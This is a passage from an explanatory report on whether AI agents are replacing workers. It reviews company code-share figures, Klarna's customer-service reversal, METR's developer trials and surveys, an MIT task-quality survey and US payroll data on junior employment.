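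Recurring work may even suit this approach better than building a browser does. Somebody has to build the checks, the claim files and the rules for release, but a company that renews contracts every year can reuse them, while a one-off project has to justify all that work by itself. If the set-up takes 300 hours of staff time, the agents save 15 hours a week and the checks need 5 hours of maintenance a week, the company recovers the 300 hours in 30 weeks and saves 10 hours a week after that.

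The calculation works only for duties that somebody has identified and knows how to check. In supplier administration, those duties could include most of the routine work but miss the one contract with an unusual notice clause. A sensible company might therefore have agents extract the notice period from every contract and have a person confirm each one once. Harlow's hidden deadline would then be on record, and a program could monitor it.

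## Evidence from company records, field trials, surveys and labour statistics

Nearly all the agents described so far worked in tests or in projects set up to see what they could do. If agents are replacing people, they should also be changing who does the work in ordinary businesses, how long it takes and how many people companies employ. There is some evidence of these changes, but it is patchy. AI writes most new code at some software companies, though people are still involved in most of it. The number of young workers on US payrolls has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while the number of older workers has changed little.

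### What companies report

Software companies publish the most figures. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%. Human developers review all of it. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the share at Snap is at least 65%. It also reports that some teams at Meta set a target for 65% of their engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they committed in the first half of 2026. Such targets make the shares harder to interpret because they give engineers a reason to use AI even when it doesn't help.

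The share of code that AI writes also does not measure the share of labour it replaces. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly end to end, but that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

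The 88% figure, the share of changes that still involve people, is compatible with almost any amount of saved labour. Suppose 100 changes would each take a developer an hour without AI, and 12 of them now take no human time. If the other 88 each need 50 minutes of attention, the total falls from 100 hours to 73. If they need only 10 minutes each, it falls to 15 hours, and the company could do the same work with a small fraction of its developers.

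DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a month later. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This need not contradict the October report, since AI may have contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed down, or its contribution may have grown since then. But the report describes an assessment, while his statement is an executive's judgment in an interview.

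The best-known case of a company replacing staff with AI is in customer service. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, which Klarna said was as much work as 700 full-time agents would do. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. It kept the assistant, so the replacement was only partly reversed.

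Klarna's experience has limited relevance to the coordinator's work because a customer starts each chat, usually asks for one thing and complains if the answer is wrong. Nobody would have opened a chat about the notice deadline in the Harlow contract. Klarna calculated the figure of 700 by converting chats into equivalent jobs, so it is not a count of people who lost their jobs.

### Faster tasks and slower organisations

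Even large time savings on one kind of work may add little to a company's total output. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in a Google team that uses agents for operational work, reports that the bottleneck moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it. In one case, Boonstra's work on a large feature for the team's agent took days and produced an enormous set of changes.

The same thing seems to happen on a larger scale. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code had shrunk by the time software reached release. They also found that the number of new apps in four major marketplaces had risen moderately, but total usage hadn't. They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low enough that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage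 of the other.

METR (2026) uses a formula for how faster coding affects a researcher's total output:

$$U=\left[\beta\,g^{\,\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $U$ is the multiple by which total output rises, $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI, and $g$ is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity $\sigma$ describes how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. METR doesn't know the value of $\sigma$ for AI research, so it tries a range.

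The choice matters a great deal. If coding took 40% of the time and becomes five times faster, total output rises 2.6-fold with $\sigma=2$ but only 1.55-fold with $\sigma=0.25$. With the lower value, even instantaneous coding wouldn't quite double total output. (Demirer and colleagues' elasticity concerns AI and human effort, not coding and other research, so borrowing it here gives only an illustration.)

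The same formula can be applied to the coordinator's job. Suppose preparing lists, memos and letters takes 40% of the week, and getting answers and decisions from people takes the other 60%. If an agent makes the preparation five times faster and $\sigma=0.25$, a company that wanted no more coordination than before could manage with about two-thirds of its coordinators. A company with only one coordinator would still need that person, who might have more time for other duties.

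### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial can show how long the same work would have taken without AI, which company records can't. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

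Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time. They overestimated the time saved by 40 percentage points on average.

That result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

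METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

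A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The saving across all ten is 31%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial measures 10%.

Agents have also made working time harder to record. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has to decide how to divide the time between them. Some developers told METR that when they could use AI, they chose different tasks or the quality of their work differed, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. In those cases, comparing time per task with and without AI means comparing different work.

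METR thinks AI probably now speeds these developers up and that its estimates are likely a lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses firmer language, describing a "material acceleration" from recent models. In the underlying update, however, METR calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase since early 2025, and the firmer wording seems to rest largely on what developers told METR.

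The trials compare developers working with AI to developers working without it. A person is present in both conditions, so the trials don't measure whether a project could use agents to manage with fewer developers.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. For the coordinator's work, even assigning by person might give misleading results. If half the coordinators in a company get agents and send out approval requests twice as fast, the finance director will take longer to reply to everybody, including the coordinators without agents. The comparison would then exaggerate the benefit of agents. Assigning whole offices would avoid this, but would require many offices.

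### Would a manager accept the result?

The broadest evidence on workplace tasks outside software comes from an MIT survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues started from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation and used GPT-4 to select tasks for which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks, and five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work then gave over 60,000 ratings, scoring answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view them.

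A rating of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers reached this level. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

| Kind of work | Answers usable without edits | Average length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
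| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Task length made surprisingly little difference to success. MIT's fitted curve gives success rates of about 63% for tasks that take a person an hour, 57% for eight hours and 53% for forty hours. Success falls much faster in METR's time-horizon data. Making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate to about 34% on METR's slope, but only to 53% on MIT's. For office and administrative work, the drop is even smaller, at 3.5 percentage points.

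The paper's title likens progress with a steep curve to a crashing wave and progress with a flat curve to a rising tide. If the curve is steep, a small improvement in models turns near-certain failure into near-certain success on tasks of a particular length. With a flat curve, success rises on short and long tasks together, which gives workers some warning. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

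Mertens and colleagues extend this trend to 2030 and get success rates of 88–97%, or 85–96% for work at least as good as an average employee's. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. If the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, as they estimate, the best models would reach a success rate of about 79% on 1.5-hour tasks by the end of 2026, but the survey includes no model recent enough to confirm this.

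These percentages are weaker evidence about agents than they seem, because every example contained all the information the model needed and the instructions limited answers to 700 words. The models answered well-specified questions, which the coordinator rarely gets. They didn't open files, use business software or ask a colleague for a missing fact.

This probably also explains part of the flat curve. If a task takes a person forty hours and the result fits on two pages, much of that time may go on finding and checking information that the survey supplied. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, have made long tasks harder for the models, and they report that 84% of answers were under 600 words. They also calculate that errors in the reported task lengths could explain the difference from METR's results only if a typical error were a factor of 5.5. Neither argument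 addresses the work left out of the examples. Mertens and colleagues do acknowledge that METR's tasks have more clearly defined outcomes, and they consider this a potentially more important explanation.

Somebody still has to check a model's answers, so a 64% success rate on administrative tasks, like a rubric score, doesn't mean that a model can take over 64% of the work. The longest tasks that the best models in the survey could complete with an 80% success rate took a person about five minutes.

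### What users believe they gain

Workers who use AI every day report much larger gains than the trials have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said tasks went three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

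Time savings can overstate the value of AI because people do more of whatever has become easy. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, though the project hardly needed one. In the coordinator's case, an agent might produce a polished weekly licence report that nobody reads.

METR came close to asking about replacement when it asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to do the same work. Taken literally, an answer between 1.4 and 2 would mean that a team with AI needs 50–71% of its former staff.

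There are good reasons not to take the gains reported in METR's survey literally. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers judged AI's effect on their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

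The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it used Claude to estimate the salaries. The survey also asked what permissions people give their agents and how they review the results. The answers would help employers judge the cost of supervision, but METR hadn't analysed them when it published.

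### Payrolls

Labour statistics measure what employers did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six US workers. It follows 25,000 firms that stayed in the data for the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation. The lab ranks over 730 occupations by how much of their work AI could affect and divides them into five groups.

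| Annual change in employment since November 2022 | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25 | +2.0% | –3.8% |

By April 2026, the number of workers aged 22–25 had fallen by about 12% in the most exposed occupations and risen by about 7% in the least exposed. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell substantially, while the number of young home health aides grew. Workers aged 22–25 made up only 7.4% of the sample's employment in November 2022, so even a sharp decline among them barely affects the total. There are weaker signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

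The type of AI use also appears to matter. Stanford researchers combined the payroll records with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. In automating uses, people delegate a task completely, while in assisting uses they work on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell or grew more slowly in occupations with a larger share of automating use. The share of assisting use had no clear relation to employment.

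This is what we would expect if delegating tasks to AI reduced the need for junior staff. But it's a correlation across occupations, and work with clear instructions and easily checked results is easy not only to delegate to a model but also to send abroad or drop in a bad year. Claude users also aren't a random sample of workers.

### Other reasons for fewer junior jobs

The cause of the decline is hard to identify because it began after US interest rates had risen steeply from March 2022. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow or raise money now for profits later. Many software companies do this, and software is also among the work most exposed to AI. Many of these companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so they would probably have cut back in 2023 even without language models.

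A cut in hiring, for any reason, also shows up first among young workers. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22–25 and about 25 of them turn 26 each year. If it hires only 12 replacements, the group shrinks by 13% in a year without any dismissals. In a workforce of 1,000, the same 13 missing hires would be a fall of only 1.3%.

The studies disagree about how much of the decline these factors explain. The earlier paper behind Stanford's indicators, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, still finds the decline after controlling for interest rates and remote work and after excluding the technology industry. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lambert and Schindler also find a fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, but can explain it by exposure to remote work. Tucker finds that some of the trends may have started before ChatGPT.

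Comparing firms within an industry should help, because they face much the same interest rates, but the results conflict. In US data, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to those that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find the same age pattern across occupations, but no relation between a firm's employment and whether it encourages the use of AI. Early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, such as cutting costs sooner, which could account for the American result. In the Danish study, encouragement may be a poor measure of how much work employees delegate to AI.

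Announcements that blame AI for job cuts are weak evidence that it has replaced workers. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, and one that has replaced people with AI may prefer not to mention it. Records of what happened to the work afterwards are more useful. If a support department is handling as many requests a year later with half the staff, no new contractors and no rise in complaints, the replacement has lasted. The company's payroll records show only part of this, because contractors are on another company's payroll.

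The signs are weaker for the economy as a whole. Stanford tracks 12 indicators of an AI-driven economic transformation. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of one, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those last two is capital's share of income, which began rising long before language models. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by changes in labour and capital, remained near its recent level.

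### Why test scores and employment differ

Models can produce a usable answer to most well-specified office questions, yet total employment in exposed occupations is still growing. One explanation is that agents aren't reliable enough to work alone, and a company saves little by cutting staff if the remaining people have to check everything. DeepMind's 88% figure fits this explanation. So does Epoch AI's experience of trying agents on its own work, where they met 65% of the requirements but produced nothing Epoch could use without revision.

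Another explanation is that companies reorganise slowly. Someone has to give the agents access to systems, write down rules that only the staff know and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Mertens and colleagues point out that the cost of this work could deter small firms in particular. The bottlenecks described by Boonstra and by Demirer and colleagues come partly from slow reorganisation and partly from agents' unreliability. A team could skip much of the reviewing if agents' code were always right, so better models would remove some of the organisational obstacles.

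The data also lag behind the technology. Stanford's payroll records end in April 2026, seven months before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Employment also responds slowly, because many companies would rather leave vacancies unfilled than dismiss people. If agents suddenly made a fifth of a company's coordinators unnecessary, and 15% of coordinators left each year and weren't replaced, their number would take about 16 months to fall by a fifth. The models of late 2026 could therefore already be replacing people without this appearing in the statistics. The statistics are much better evidence about earlier models, which had years to affect employment and changed the total only modestly.

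The amount of work may also grow as each task takes less labour. A company whose coordinators can handle twice as many renewals may start reviewing contracts that it used to renew without reading, and keep all its staff. Stanford's measure of exposure doesn't account for such changes in demand. This growth can't be relied on, though, since the app marketplaces gained more apps without any increase in use.

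For work like the coordinator's, reliability and missing context seem the most important of these explanations at present. If they were the main obstacle, jobs would shrink first where requests are short or results are easy to check. Customer service and software fit that description, and both are among the fields where the number of young workers has fallen substantially. The remote-work and interest-rate explanations also fit software well, but they fit customer service less obviously. Payrolls for 2027 will provide a clearer test. If the newest agents can do administrative jobs, companies should begin to hire fewer coordinators of every age, including experienced ones, while the number of contracts, suppliers and staff to look after stays the same.
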